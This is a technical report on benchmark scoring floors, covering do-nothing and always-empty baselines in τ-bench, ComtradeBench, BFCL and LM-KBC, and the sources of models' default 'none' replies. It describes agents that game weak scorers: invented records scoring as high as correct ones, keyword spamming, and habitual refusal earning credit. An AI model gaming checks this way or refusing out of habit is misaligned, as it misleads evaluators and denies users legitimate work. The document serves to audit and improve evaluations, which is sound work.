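Removing the tasks that require no action lowers a do-nothing agent's score to zero, but it also gives a perfect score to an agent that refunds every non-refundable ticket. Customer-service work includes refusing requests, so a company would probably want to know about this behavior before using the agent. Kapoor and colleagues similarly note that a web agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's credit card details both score zero, though the leak is far more harmful. Capping the number of no-action tasks, which a later section covers, is a compromise.

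A test can keep these tasks and still fail the do-nothing agent by requiring evidence of the agent's work. The simplest evidence is a logged step, such as looking up the booking. This fits the checklist website's recommendation to measure the process alongside the outcome. Requiring a particular step can be too strict, though, if an agent could properly refuse without it, for example because the customer has already said that the ticket is non-refundable.

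A stated reason is closer to what a customer needs, but harder to score. If the scorer only searches for the word "non-refundable", the spamming agent will probably pass again. A language model can judge the reason instead, but WebArena's judge accepted empty replies, so the test maker should run the do-nothing agent again after the repair. It would also make sense to run an agent that gives everyone the same polite refusal, because in customer service a model's default reply is more likely to be "I'm sorry, I can't do that" than silence.

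Whatever the evidence is, the scorer has to compare it with the facts. Zhang and colleagues show what happens otherwise, using ComtradeBench, a test that some of them had built. In it, an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service and submits them with a summary and a log of its work. The original scorer checked whether the summary and log looked right, but not whether the records were correct. A submission with no records but a summary and log that looked right scored 0.648 out of 1. Invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

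A real model also benefited from this. On one task, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.523 under the original scorer but 0 when Zhang and colleagues compared its submissions with the true records. A refusal scorer that only checks whether the agent gave some reason would have the same weakness.

Test makers also need to make sure that an explanation for abstaining doesn't count as a wrong answer. Agents in AssistantBench, a test of web research, are supposed to return a blank if they can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that the scaffold's instructions conflicted with this rule, and models sometimes put their explanation for abstaining in the answer field. The scorer counted the explanation as an answer, which lowered the models' accuracy.

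The third agent in the table still scores 38% under the strictest rule. It reads every booking and gives a true reason whenever refusal is correct, so on those 19 tasks it looks the same as an agent with good judgement. Only its failure on the other 31 tasks shows that it refuses out of habit. Requiring evidence can therefore deny credit to agents that do no work, but the test still needs separate scores for tasks where refusal is correct and tasks where it isn't.

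### Whether the successors to τ-bench fixed it

τ²-bench, the successor, adds a telecom part. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it addresses several known problems with the original's tasks and scoring. Its rules suggest that the do-nothing problem is at least partly still there. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the October 2025 release scored airline and retail tasks by multiplying a database check by a check for required text. An agent that does nothing passes both checks if the task calls for no change and no text, just as in the original.

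The March 2026 release kept this rule for the airline tasks. For 112 of the 114 retail tasks, it added a language model that judges whether the conversation meets a list of written conditions. A condition such as "the agent explains that the order can't be changed" would provide evidence that the original lacked. But only 40 of those 112 tasks have any conditions. Success in the other 72, and in the two retail tasks that the scorer grades by the database alone, depends only on the final database. A do-nothing agent would pass any of these 74 tasks (own calculation) whose target is the starting state.

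The number of such tasks may also have changed, because the same release edited the reference actions or customer instructions of some airline and retail tasks. The 38% and 6.0% from the original therefore don't carry over, and getting the right figures would require a do-nothing run on each release. Researchers still use the basic rule. *Divergent Paths* (2026), for instance, counts an attempt as successful when the final database and the required messages match the reference. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* labels every result with its release and compares scores only within one release, a sensible precaution for floors too.

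On the telecom tasks, the scorer checks conditions in the simulated environment, and for 20 of the 114 it also checks the agent's actions. A do-nothing agent should fail any of those 20 that require at least one action. On the other 94, its result depends on whether the conditions already hold at the start.

### Tests where the right action is to make no call

Some tests of tool use contain empty items on purpose. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) gives a model a request and descriptions of some functions, and checks whether the model calls the right one with the right values. In its irrelevance category, none of the functions fits the request, so the model should make no call. A model that never calls anything would get a perfect score in that category.

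A do-nothing agent would score near zero in the categories that require a call. Zhang and colleagues ran prepared replies to 400 BFCL items through the part of the scorer that compares a call with its specification. The scorer accepted the correct call all 400 times and rejected every call with altered values, invented content, a wrong function name or no arguments. The agent's overall score therefore depends almost entirely on the weight given to the irrelevance category.

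That weight can differ a lot from the category's share of the items. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, of which 900 require a call and 100 require none. If the overall score is plain accuracy, a model that never calls a function gets 10%. Suppose instead that the 900 items form four categories, the 100 form a fifth, and the overall score is the average of the five category scores. The same model now gets 20%, though the items and its replies are unchanged. In general,

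**floor = w₁π₁ + w₂π₂ + … + wₙπₙ**

where w is a category's weight in the overall score and π is the share of its items that require no call. The weights add up to 1.

A test maker may have good reason to weight no-call items heavily, since a needless call may send an email or spend money. But the weight also affects how the test ranks a cautious model against an eager one. For example, a cautious model might get 95% of the no-call items and 70% of the others right, while an eager model gets 60% and 80%. If a tenth of the items are no-call, the eager model leads on plain accuracy by 78% to 72.5%. If the score instead averages five equally weighted categories, one no-call and four that require a call, and each model is equally accurate across those four, the eager model's lead shrinks to 76% against 75%. If the no-call category counted for a third of the score, the cautious model would lead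 by about five points.

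## Telling knowledge from silence in published results

Readers can often work out from published scores what an always-empty baseline would get on a test, even if the organisers keep the answers private and readers can't run the baseline themselves. LM-KBC, the yearly knowledge-base contest, is a good example because its organisers published precision, recall and F1 for every system and question type in 2025. The row counts and floors below are this report's own calculations from those scores, except where a source is named.

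### How the 2025 contest worked

LM-KBC started in 2022. Each row gives a subject and a relation, such as a person and "city of death", and may have no correct answer, one or hundreds. Older tests of this kind, such as LAMA, asked only about facts that exist. Kalo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preface* that a model taking LAMA never has to decide whether a subject has any answer.

The rules have changed almost every year. The 2024 edition capped the size of the model but let teams supply it with outside text (Albert-Roulhac, 2026, *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models*). In 2025, every team had to use the same small open model, Qwen3-8B, and could not train it further or look anything up (LM-KBC, 2025, *Knowledge Base Construction from Pre-trained Language Models*). That makes the 2025 results easier to audit than most, since the systems differ only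 in how they prompt the model and process its replies.

*LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of five systems on 477 test rows. Four relations have 100 rows each: a person's city of death, the stock exchanges where a company trades, the area of a place and the capacity of a venue. The other rows cover a country's land neighbours (67 rows) and all the winners of an award (10 rows). Only city of death, stock exchange and land neighbours can have an empty answer.

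The organisers drew the rows from Wikidata and corrected them by hand. They oversampled long answer lists to keep single-answer subjects from dominating. They also took about half of each relation's subjects from well-known entities and half from obscure ones, and mixed short and long names. None of these rules limits the number of empty rows, and the published descriptions of the 2024 and 2026 editions don't mention a limit. In 2024 the organisers chose some relations because they have many empty answers, which makes sense if the aim is to test whether a model can tell that no answer exists. But it also means that nobody deliberately set the minimum score a model can get by always replying "no answer".

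### Precision near 1 and recall near 0

*Judge, Generator, Executioner* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025) reports that the system that came last had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.03 on questions about area. The precision is high mainly because the scorer gives a blank a precision of 1, even though every place has an area and so no blank can be right on these questions. Over 100 rows, a precision of 0.98 means that 98 replies were either blank or right, and a recall of 0.03 means that 3 were right. The system therefore left 95 rows blank and gave 2 wrong numbers.

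On capacity, it had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.00, which by the same arithmetic means 82 blanks and 18 wrong answers. On awards, it left 7 of the 10 rows blank and found no winners.

On city of death, by contrast, the system's F1 was 0.52, close to the winner's 0.56. Many of its blank answers probably happened to be right, since a system that could hardly name an area or a capacity is unlikely to be nearly the best at naming where people died.

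Most of these blanks were probably accidental. The system generated 15 to 18 candidate answers per question, used the model to judge them and dropped those that scored badly. The scorer treated 396 of the 477 rows as blank, but when Clay and colleagues checked their submission, they found only one row with an explicit empty list. They suspect that the scorer read some badly formatted answers as empty. They also found that the scorer gives a precision of 1 to any row missing from the file.

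The system's overall score was 0.2159, slightly above the 0.212 of the organisers' baseline, which asks Qwen3-8B each question after showing it five solved examples. The overall score is an average over rows. To see this for the last-placed system, multiply each relation's F1 by its number of rows:

**(10 × 0 + 100 × 0.39 + 67 × 0.1343 + 100 × 0.03 + 100 × 0 + 100 × 0.52) / 477 = 103.0 / 477 = 0.216**

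The terms stand for awards, stock exchange, land neighbours, area, capacity and city of death. The same sum for the baseline is 100.9 points, so the last-placed system beat the baseline by about two rows.

Albert-Roulhac describes the score as an average over relations, but that doesn't fit the published totals. If every relation counted equally, the baseline would outscore the last-placed system, 0.224 to 0.179.

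### Estimating the floor on city of death

A person has at most one city of death, which makes it possible to work backwards from the scores to the replies. Out of the 100 rows, let n be the number that are empty and C the number of cities that a system gets right. Let Bₑ be its blanks on empty rows and Bₐ its blanks on answerable rows. The scorer gives a precision of 1 to every blank and a recall of 1 to every empty row, so

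**100 × precision = Bₑ + Bₐ + C**

**100 × recall = n + C**

**100 × F1 = Bₑ + C**

Subtracting the third line from the second leaves n − Bₑ, the number of empty rows for which the system wrongly returned a city. For a system that never returns a blank, this is the number of empty rows. The baseline had a recall of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.08, a difference of 57 rows. The fourth-placed system, which Sam (2025) describes in *Examining 4-bit quantized Qwen3-8B for object prediction @ LM-KBC 2025*, had a recall of 0.66 and an F1 of 0.09, also a difference of 57 rows.

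If either system left a few empty rows blank, the true number of empty rows would be higher than 57. But it can't be higher than 58, because every empty row adds a full point of recall to every system, and the lowest recall in the table is 0.58. City of death therefore had 57 or 58 empty rows, and a file of blanks would have scored 0.57 or 0.58.

The winner scored 0.56. None of the five systems did better on city of death than a file with nothing in it.

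Clay and colleagues report separately that their system left 90% of all empty rows blank, which makes it possible to find the floor for the whole test. The system's overall recall was 0.2390 and its overall F1 was 0.2159. The difference equals 11 of the test's 477 rows, and these are the empty rows that the system answered. If those 11 rows are the remaining 10%, the test had 110 empty rows and the floor was 110/477, or 0.231. The baseline and the last-placed system both scored below that.

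The system got 99 of its 103 points from blanks, so its accuracy on empty rows (E) is 0.90. It earned the other four on the 367 answerable rows, where its accuracy (A) is 0.01. The baseline has almost the same total, 101 points, but earned roughly 90 or more of them by answering.

Clay and colleagues had noticed the problem themselves. They submitted an empty file to the leaderboard for the validation set, a separate set of rows that teams use while developing their systems. It scored 0.203, compared with 0.200 for the baseline. This experiment required no computing and is probably the most useful one any of the teams published.

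In a companion study, *Noise or Nuance* (2025), the same three researchers tested ways of filtering out bad answers on 100 training rows. Having the model judge each answer raised F1 from 0.152 to 0.360, while recall stayed about the same (0.310 before, 0.305 after), so the gain came from removing answers. The F1 figures match a calculation from average precision and average recall. Calculated that way, a file of blanks scores about 0.33 if a fifth of the rows are empty. If about a fifth of the sample's rows were empty, as in the validation set, the best filter scored only slightly higher than a file of blanks, and the other three, at 0.205 to 0.313, scored lower.

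### Comparing the systems with the floor

The table gives each system's F1 next to the floor. The last column combines awards, area and capacity, the three relations where a blank answer is never correct. The floors for single relations could be off by one row.

| System | All 477 rows | City of death | Stock exchange | Land neighbours | No empty rows (210 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-empty baseline | 0.231 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
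| First place | 0.444 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Second place | 0.405 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Third place | 0.398 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Fourth place | 0.241 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Last place | 0.216 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.212 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

The top three systems score well above the floor, so they clearly did more than reply "no answer". The land-neighbour scores also show this, because replying "no answer" more often could not raise a system's score from 0.15 to 0.89.

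But the systems are much closer together in the last column. The fourth-placed system is level with the top two there, and the baseline is level with the third-placed system. Kalo and colleagues also note that the systems improved only marginally on the baseline for these three relations. The winner beat the baseline by 111 points in total, about three-quarters of which came from correct blanks on city of death and stock exchange.

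The organisers' baseline had a weak overall score, since an empty file would have beaten it. Sam concluded that the baseline was strong because the fourth-placed system beat it by only a little. That is closer to the truth for what Qwen3-8B could recall, because most of the later gains came from deciding when not to answer.

### Deserved blanks and habitual ones

The formulas for city of death give each system's full breakdown of replies, which shows whether its blank replies fell mainly on the rows without an answer. The table assumes 57 such rows; with 58, no count would change by more than one.

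| System | Empty rows left blank (of 57) | Empty rows given a city | Right city (of 43) | Wrong city | Answerable rows left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 49 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 29 |
| Second place | 33 | 24 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Third place | 51 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 39 |
| Fourth place | 0 | 57 | 9 | 34 | 0 |
| Last place | 51 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 39 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0 | 57 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The third-placed and last-placed systems both left 89% of the empty rows blank, but also 91% of the answerable ones. Neither shows any sign of distinguishing living people from dead ones, and their F1 scores of 0.54 and 0.52 come almost entirely from the number of blanks.

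The second-placed system had a similar problem at a lower rate of blanks, 58% against 56%. *Combining Self-Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Divide-and-Conquer* (He and Razniewski, 2025) reports a gain of 0.33 over the baseline on city of death as one of its largest. But the system and the baseline have the same recall, with about eight correct cities each, so the entire gain comes from 33 correct blanks. The prompt was to answer "none" if uncertain, and the model seems to have been about equally uncertain about both groups.

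Only the winner, ReWiSe, left a noticeably larger share of the empty rows blank (86%) than of the rows with a city (67%). With so few rows, that difference is a little over two standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence that ReWiSe has some ability to tell empty rows from the others. It gave a city for only 22 people and got 7 right, while the baseline gave one for all 100 and got 8 right. Someone filling a knowledge base would much prefer ReWiSe's output to the baseline's, and might also prefer it to an empty file, depending on how much harm the 15 wrong entries would do. The empty file gets a slightly higher F1 than ReWiSe because a correct blank counts as much as a correct city.

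Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq (2025), in *ReWiSe*, suggest that the task is hard because a text that reports a death is conclusive, while a text that describes someone as alive may be old. One of their hand-written examples for the model gives the answer "None" for a living photographer because no information suggests he has died. The same reasoning gives "None" for anyone the model knows little about, which may be why ReWiSe left 29 of the 43 answerable rows blank.

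For stock exchanges, the blank answers seem much more likely to reflect knowledge. The counts are approximate because a company can trade on several exchanges, and a partly correct list makes the subtraction inexact. ReWiSe left about 80% of the empty rows blank and about 22% of the answerable ones. The rates were about 91% and 33% for the second-placed system, and about 79% and 20% for the third. All three must have been able to distinguish listed from unlisted companies to some extent. Perhaps this is easier because texts often state explicitly that a company is privately held, as in Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq's own example for this relation.

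The last-placed system again left most rows blank in both groups, 91% and 77%. Its F1 of 0.39 is below the floor of 0.43.

The same system can rely on knowledge for one relation and on a default response for another. The third-placed system separates listed from unlisted companies quite well but does not separate living people from dead ones, and this difference is not visible in its overall score of 0.398.

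### Why the 2026 figures look different

For the 2026 edition, Khalil and Mourad put the share of living people in the city-of-death rows at about 40%, well below the 57% estimated here for 2025. Rows for people whose city of death is unknown are also empty, but they can't explain much of the gap. Khalil and Mourad report that no relation is more than 42% empty in the 2026 training data, so if the 40% refers to the same data, unknown cities add at most about two points.

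A difference between the parts of the data seems more likely. In the 2025 validation set, the baseline's recall on city of death was 0.55 and its F1 was 0.10, according to Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq. That implies 45 empty rows. Two variants that Sam tried on the same set, with F1 scores of 0.16 and 0.08, also give 45. So within one edition, the share of empty rows was 45% in the validation set and 57% in the test set. If the organisers sampled 100 people for each set without controlling for empty rows, a gap that large would arise by chance slightly less than one time in ten.

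Chance is a less convincing explanation for a gap between 40% and 57%, because it would produce a gap that large less than one time in fifty. None of the data corrections that AKBC listed in May 2026 would obviously change how many people count as living, so the mismatch remains partly unexplained. Counting the empty rows in the public training and validation files would settle the question for those sets. The test set's answers are private, so settling it there would require submitting blank answers.

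The uncertainty greatly affects how one reads the 2026 results. Khalil and Mourad's system had a recall of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.57 on city of death. By the formula for recall, the empty rows and the correctly named cities add up to 63. The published scores fit both 40 empty rows and 57. If 40 rows were empty, the system named 23 cities correctly and beat the floor by 17 points, but if 57 were empty, it named only 6 and matched the floor.

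The same goes for another system, *REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026), which scored 0.53 on city of death. Removing the step that decides whether an answer exists lowered F1 on the validation set from 0.50 to 0.36 for city of death and from 0.76 to 0.57 for stock exchange. This shows that the step raises the score, but not that it recognises empty rows, because blanking rows at random would also raise the score where a blank is more likely to be right than the model's guess.

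### A procedure for auditing a score

The same audit works for other tests with empty items. It has four steps, and the first needs no model.

1. **Compute the floor.** Run a file of blanks in the official format through the scorer. If there is a leaderboard with private answers, submit the file there too, because the two may not agree. In June 2026, Bui (2026), in *Discrepancy in metrics between local and leaderboard*, reported a precision of 0.25 on capacity with the local script and 0.34 on the leaderboard, and asked whether the handling of empty predictions was to blame. The organisers fixed the leaderboard but didn't say what had caused the difference.

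2. **Split every score into E and A.** This only requires averaging the empty and the answerable rows separately. Anyone who has the answers can do it in a few lines of code, and organisers with private answers could publish both numbers without giving away any row.

3. **Tabulate the replies against the answer key.** For empty rows, count how many the system left blank and how many it answered. For answerable rows, count right answers, wrong answers and blanks. Then compare the rate of blanks in the two groups, since only a clearly higher rate on the empty rows suggests that the system can detect missing answers. Missing rows and unreadable replies should get their own counts, since otherwise a formatting fault can pass for caution, as it may have done for the last-placed system.

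4. **Compare each system with the floor, within each group and overall.** A group here is a relation, but it could be a language or a type of task. The overall comparison alone would have missed that no system beat silence on city of death. Looking at that relation alone would have hidden how far the top three were above the floor on the whole test.

A reader who has only a table of results can still do part of this. If each row has at most one answer and the scorer follows LM-KBC's conventions, recall minus F1 is the share of all rows that are empty but that the system answered, and precision minus F1 is the share that are answerable but that it left blank. The share of empty rows must lie between the largest value of recall minus F1 and the smallest recall among all the systems. On city of death, these limits were 0.57 and 0.58. The limits are further apart if every system leaves many rows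 blank or if the weakest system still finds many correct answers.

With longer answer lists, the subtraction gives only a rough estimate, because partial credit makes the three measures differ even on rows where nothing is blank. It doesn't work at all if the paper reports only F1, and a count of blanks would then help a good deal. LM-KBC printed the number of empty predictions next to the scores of its 2024 baselines, but the 2025 results table has no such column. That column would have shown immediately that the scorer treated more than four-fifths of the last-placed system's replies as blank.

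## Finding out where a model's default reply comes from

Counting how often a model gives an empty answer can show that it defaults to "none", but not why. The model may assign higher probability to some answer words regardless of the question. The examples in its prompt may contain many empty answers. Or its developers may have tuned the threshold for answering on data with a particular share of empty-answer items. Many models have the opposite default and answer almost everything, so one can't assume that the default is "none".

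### A preference for certain answer words

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In multiple-choice tests, scorers often take the letter with the highest probability as the answer, so a model that gives "A" a higher probability than "B" even without the question is biased towards A. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, measured this bias for MMLU, a test of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. They removed the question, replaced the text of all four options with the word "choice", averaged each letter's probability over all 24 orderings, and found that every model they tested favoured A.

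GPT-2, the oldest of these models, got almost every MMLU question right when A was correct and almost none right otherwise. This gives a score of about 25% on the whole test, the same as guessing, so the overall score doesn't reveal the pattern. Moore and colleagues built four altered versions of MMLU, each with a different letter that is never correct, and took the lowest of a model's four accuracies as its score. This works like changing the empty share, except that it sets the share of one letter to zero.

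GPT-2 scored 0.7% on the version where A is never correct and 32 to 34% on the other three, which is nearly what a program that always answers A would get. Mistral scored 39.3% on ordinary MMLU, but 27.3% when A was never correct and 45 to 51% on the other versions. Llama 3's scores varied much less, from 56.0% to 62.9%. Moore and colleagues also tried asking about each letter separately and comparing the probability of the word "best", so that no letter would be favored as a reply. They call this sufficient mitigation in their abstract, but in their results it only weakens the effect in some models. Mistral still scored 10.7% when A was never correct and at least 30% otherwise.

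Those models are small and old, and they saw no worked examples, but newer models still prefer certain answer letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 versions of open-weight models on 12 multiple-choice tests, putting every question to each model with its options in several orders. Answers changed with the order mostly when the model's top two options were close in probability, and the changed answers tended towards letters the model already favoured. A preference for a letter therefore seems to act mainly as a tie-breaker. Dividing out the preference made the answers less lopsided, but almost as many still changed with the order.

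Yes-or-no questions are closer to the choice between answering and abstaining. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models whether conclusions containing words such as "probably" follow from short premises, with step-by-step reasoning off or low where they could set it. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions whose answer is yes or on questions whose answer is no, whichever was lower. Only nine models beat the 50% expected from coin-flipping. The smallest Qwen3 model got 94% of the "yes" questions and 9.5% of the "no" questions right, while Granite 3.2 8B got 29% and 89%. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" in all the models it covers, so the direction of the lean seems to depend on the models and questions.

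These studies did not measure the word "none", but an empty reply has another advantage over a named answer. It is usually written only one way, while the probability of a non-empty answer is spread over many candidates. Suppose a model is asked where a person died and gives "none" a probability of 30% and seven cities 10% each. Its most likely reply is "none", even though it gives a 70% probability to the person having died in one of those cities.

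### Examples in the prompt

Prompts often include a few solved examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models favour the label that appears most often in these examples and the one that appears last. Ending the prompt with an example whose answer is "no answer" could therefore make the model give that reply more often without helping it recognise empty-answer items.

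Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, tested something close to this with 13 models. In their test set, 154 of the 614 questions have no answer in the report. They gave each model two answerable examples and then added an unanswerable one at the end. Twelve of the 13 models then left more answerable questions blank, and the average share left blank rose from 10.5% to 14.2%. The share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 17.1% to 14.3%, but one model, Llama 4 Scout, accounted for more than half of that improvement.

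The example changed when the models answered, but the answers they still gave were about as good as before. The new blanks weren't well chosen, since about three-quarters of the 272 answers that the models withdrew from answerable questions had earned an F1 of at least 0.5. The average score fell by 1.3 points, but the same changes in behavior would have raised it if more than about half of the items had had empty answers (own calculation). Because the unanswerable example was also the third example, the study can't fully separate the effect of its content from that of a longer prompt.

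Changing the mix of examples can also have very uneven effects. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B as a judge that replies "Yes" or "No" to whether another model's answer matches the reference. They kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. On one video test, humans accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 55 to 58% when one or two of its examples were "Yes", but 86% when three were. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge was already biased towards "Yes", so extra "Yes" examples increased the bias while extra "No" examples only cancelled it. For each test, they tried only one set with three "Yes" examples, and that set also had a different mix of question types, so the size of the jump is uncertain.

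Overall accuracy can hide this kind of shift. *Instruction Boundary* (Ling, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, an old model, on logic questions, half of which had "Unknown" as the correct answer. Adding examples to the prompt hardly changed overall accuracy, which went from 48.8% to 50.0%. But accuracy on the "Unknown" questions fell from 76% to 0.6%, while accuracy on the others rose from 21% to 99%. According to the paper, the examples carried only the rarer labels, which include "Unknown", so the direction of the shift is puzzling.

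### Why the best threshold moves with the empty share

Some systems estimate how likely it is that an answer exists and reply only if this probability passes a threshold. Let p be the probability that an answer exists and r the average credit that the system earns when it answers an answerable item. Answering earns rp on average and a blank earns 1 − p, so the earlier rule of answering only when a guess is the better bet becomes

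**p > 1 / (1 + r)**

The empty share doesn't appear in this rule, but it affects p. A system that learned from data with few empty items will overestimate p on a test with many. If the two kinds of item are otherwise alike in both datasets, the correction is

**odds on the test = odds from training × [(1 − π₁)/π₁] ÷ [(1 − π₀)/π₀]**

where the odds are p/(1 − p), π₀ is the empty share in training and π₁ is the share on the test.

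In SQuAD 2.0, about a third of the training questions have no answer, compared with almost half of the test questions, so the correction halves the odds that an answer exists. In *U-Net*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2018) built a system that estimates the probability that a question has an answer. They noted that the default threshold of 0.5 suited the training set but not the test set, and after comparing scores at different thresholds, they chose 0.7 for their submission.

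The formulas give nearly the same number. U-Net earned an F1 of about 0.85 on answerable questions when it didn't have to decide whether to answer. With r = 0.85, it should answer on the test if p is above 0.54. That threshold corresponds to 0.70 on the training scale (own calculation). The close match is partly luck, and Sun and colleagues report only a slightly better overall F1, but the direction is as expected.

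The threshold that scores best on a test can work poorly in use. If only 10% of real questions had no answer, U-Net should answer whenever its uncorrected probability was above about 0.21 (own calculation). At a threshold of 0.7, it would withhold many good answers. A builder can check how much a system depends on the share of no-answer questions by resampling the training data to a different share and refitting the threshold. If the threshold changes a lot, part of the system's default reply comes from that share.

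### A 2026 system that often replies "none"

Khalil and Mourad's entry in the 2026 knowledge-base contest uses both empty examples and a fitted threshold. It runs on the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which was not trained to follow instructions, so the prompt is a list of completed lines followed by an unfinished one. For city of death, the prompt has 12 examples, and about a third of the examples for this kind of question end in "none". That share is within the range of the training data, where 18 to 42% of rows are empty for the three relations that allow an empty answer.

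The system then names a city only if at least 40% of 128 completions agree on it. Khalil and Mourad refit this threshold whenever they change the number of samples or examples.

A separate step checks whether the person is alive. The prompt has ten examples, five of living people and five of dead ones, and the model completes a sentence about the new person 16 times. If all 16 completions are "alive", the system returns an empty list even if the first step found a city. This catches living people for whom the model repeatedly gives the same city.

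Across the whole test, the system's empty-list replies had a precision of 0.722, a recall of 0.892 and an F1 of 0.798. Without the check on living people, F1 was 0.773, so most of the result comes from the examples and the threshold. Both F1 scores are well above the floor of about 0.33.

But nearly all of the system's wrong blanks are for people who do have a known city of death. If a fifth of the 475 rows are empty, a precision of 0.722 implies about 33 wrong blanks in total. The city-of-death scores, a precision of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.57, imply 33 on that relation alone (own calculations).

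The evidence that the system can tell living people from dead people depends on how many of the 100 rows have an empty correct answer. If 40 do, the system left 85% of those rows blank and 55% of the answerable ones, and the evidence is good. If 57 do, as in 2025, the rates are 89% and 77%, and the evidence is weak (own calculations).

An empty reply reflects knowledge to the extent that it depends on the person in question. The 128 samples provide some information about the person, because a model that knows where someone died should keep naming the same city. The threshold for naming a city, however, depends on the share of people on the test who are alive. Suppose that share is 40% and the model knows nothing about whether a particular person is alive. Naming a city then gives a higher expected score than a blank only if the city would be right more than 67% of the time for someone who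 has died. If 10% of the people were alive, 11% would be enough. If more than half were alive, a blank would always be the better choice (own calculations).

Using the proportions this way is within the contest's rules, and it is sensible if real use has the same mix. But the score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on other mixes. In a database of medieval rulers, nobody is alive, and the 40% threshold would remove correct cities whenever the samples disagreed, mostly to avoid an error that can't occur there. The check on living people should carry over better because it concerns the individual, though it could have its own default. For a person unfamiliar to the model, all 16 completions might be "alive" just because that word is more common.

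Bui and colleagues deliberately designed their system to return an empty list both when a fact doesn't exist and when the evidence for it is insufficient. That may suit a user who wants few errors, but nobody can tell from the output which reason applied.

### Many models lean towards answering

Eltahir and colleagues' answer-pooling study (September 2026) shows how strong the opposite default can be. It combined the 20 options from five questions into each list, then removed the correct answers to two of the questions. The correct answers to the other three and all the wrong options remained as distractors.

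A model's accuracy on the answerable items doesn't predict how many of the empty items it answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were both right on about 75% of the answerable items, but Flash answered 28% of the empty ones and Flash-Lite answered 70%. The three Qwen text models answered 90 to 100% of the empty items on every test, including exams in science and in Chinese. A high share of empty items lowers the score of a model that answers most of them.

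*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* had already reported this tendency in 2024, using a test in which models sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories. GPT-4 chose the correct category for 69% of the messages. When the researchers replaced the correct category with "none-of-them", GPT-4 chose the new option only 1.8% of the time. The models did better on simple reading questions, where GPT-4 detected 80% of the missing answers and humans detected 96%.

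A model that over-answers may still have information about what is missing. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) computes a score from the model's state just before it replies, positive if the model leans towards answering and negative if it leans towards abstaining. The score separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance across 30 combinations of model and dataset. Even so, an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions had positive scores, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model. For some of these questions, a different threshold might have made the model abstain.

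In that study a Qwen model had the lowest rate, while in the pooling study the Qwen models had some of the highest. The results don't conflict, because the versions and formats differed, but they show that knowing who made a model doesn't reliably predict its default. Testers have to measure each model's default with the prompt and answer format that the test uses.

### Three probes for a default reply

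One way to find a model's default reply is to remove the item's content and see which reply the model still gives. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a standard method that keeps the prompt's examples but replaces the real query with "N/A", a mask symbol or an empty string, and averages each label's probability over the three. Running this with and without the examples separates the bias the examples create from the bias built into the model.

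The result also gives a baseline for real items. Suppose a model must choose between "none" and "answerable", and it gives "none" a probability of 80% on the contentless queries and 85% on a real item. The odds of "none" rose from 4 to about 5.7, so the item's content multiplied them by only about 1.4, and most of the 85% comes from the model's default.

This probe is harder to interpret on tests with empty items, because "none" can be the correct reply to a question without a passage. Moore and colleagues avoid this problem in multiple-choice tests by giving every option the same neutral text. In other formats, comparing models or prompts on the same contentless query is safer than interpreting one rate alone. A reply that stays the same without the passage may also be a good guess rather than a default. Eltahir and colleagues' models still correctly answered 47 to 67% of the questions in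 RACE, a set of school reading exams, without the passages.

A builder could also vary the share of empty examples in the prompt. With 12 examples, the builder could run the test with 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 of them empty, and plot the rate of blank replies separately for empty and answerable items. If both rates rise together, the examples are only shifting the default. Any fitted threshold should stay fixed across the runs, since refitting it could hide the effect.

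Each share needs several sets of examples. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, accuracy with a single worked example varied by up to 18 points depending on which example they drew, more than the average difference between any two kinds of prompt. The range should also include both extra "Yes" and extra "No" examples, because only the extra "Yes" examples affected their judge.

The remaining probe is to reword or relabel the empty option. Eltahir and colleagues did this while keeping the questions and deleted answers the same. The table shows the percentage of empty items that six of their models answered.

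| Model | Pooled list, instructions allow "none" | Ordinary question, instructions allow "none" | Ordinary question, "none of these" printed as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8 | 30.0 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7 | 57.2 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3 | 77.7 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 97.5 | 45.7 |

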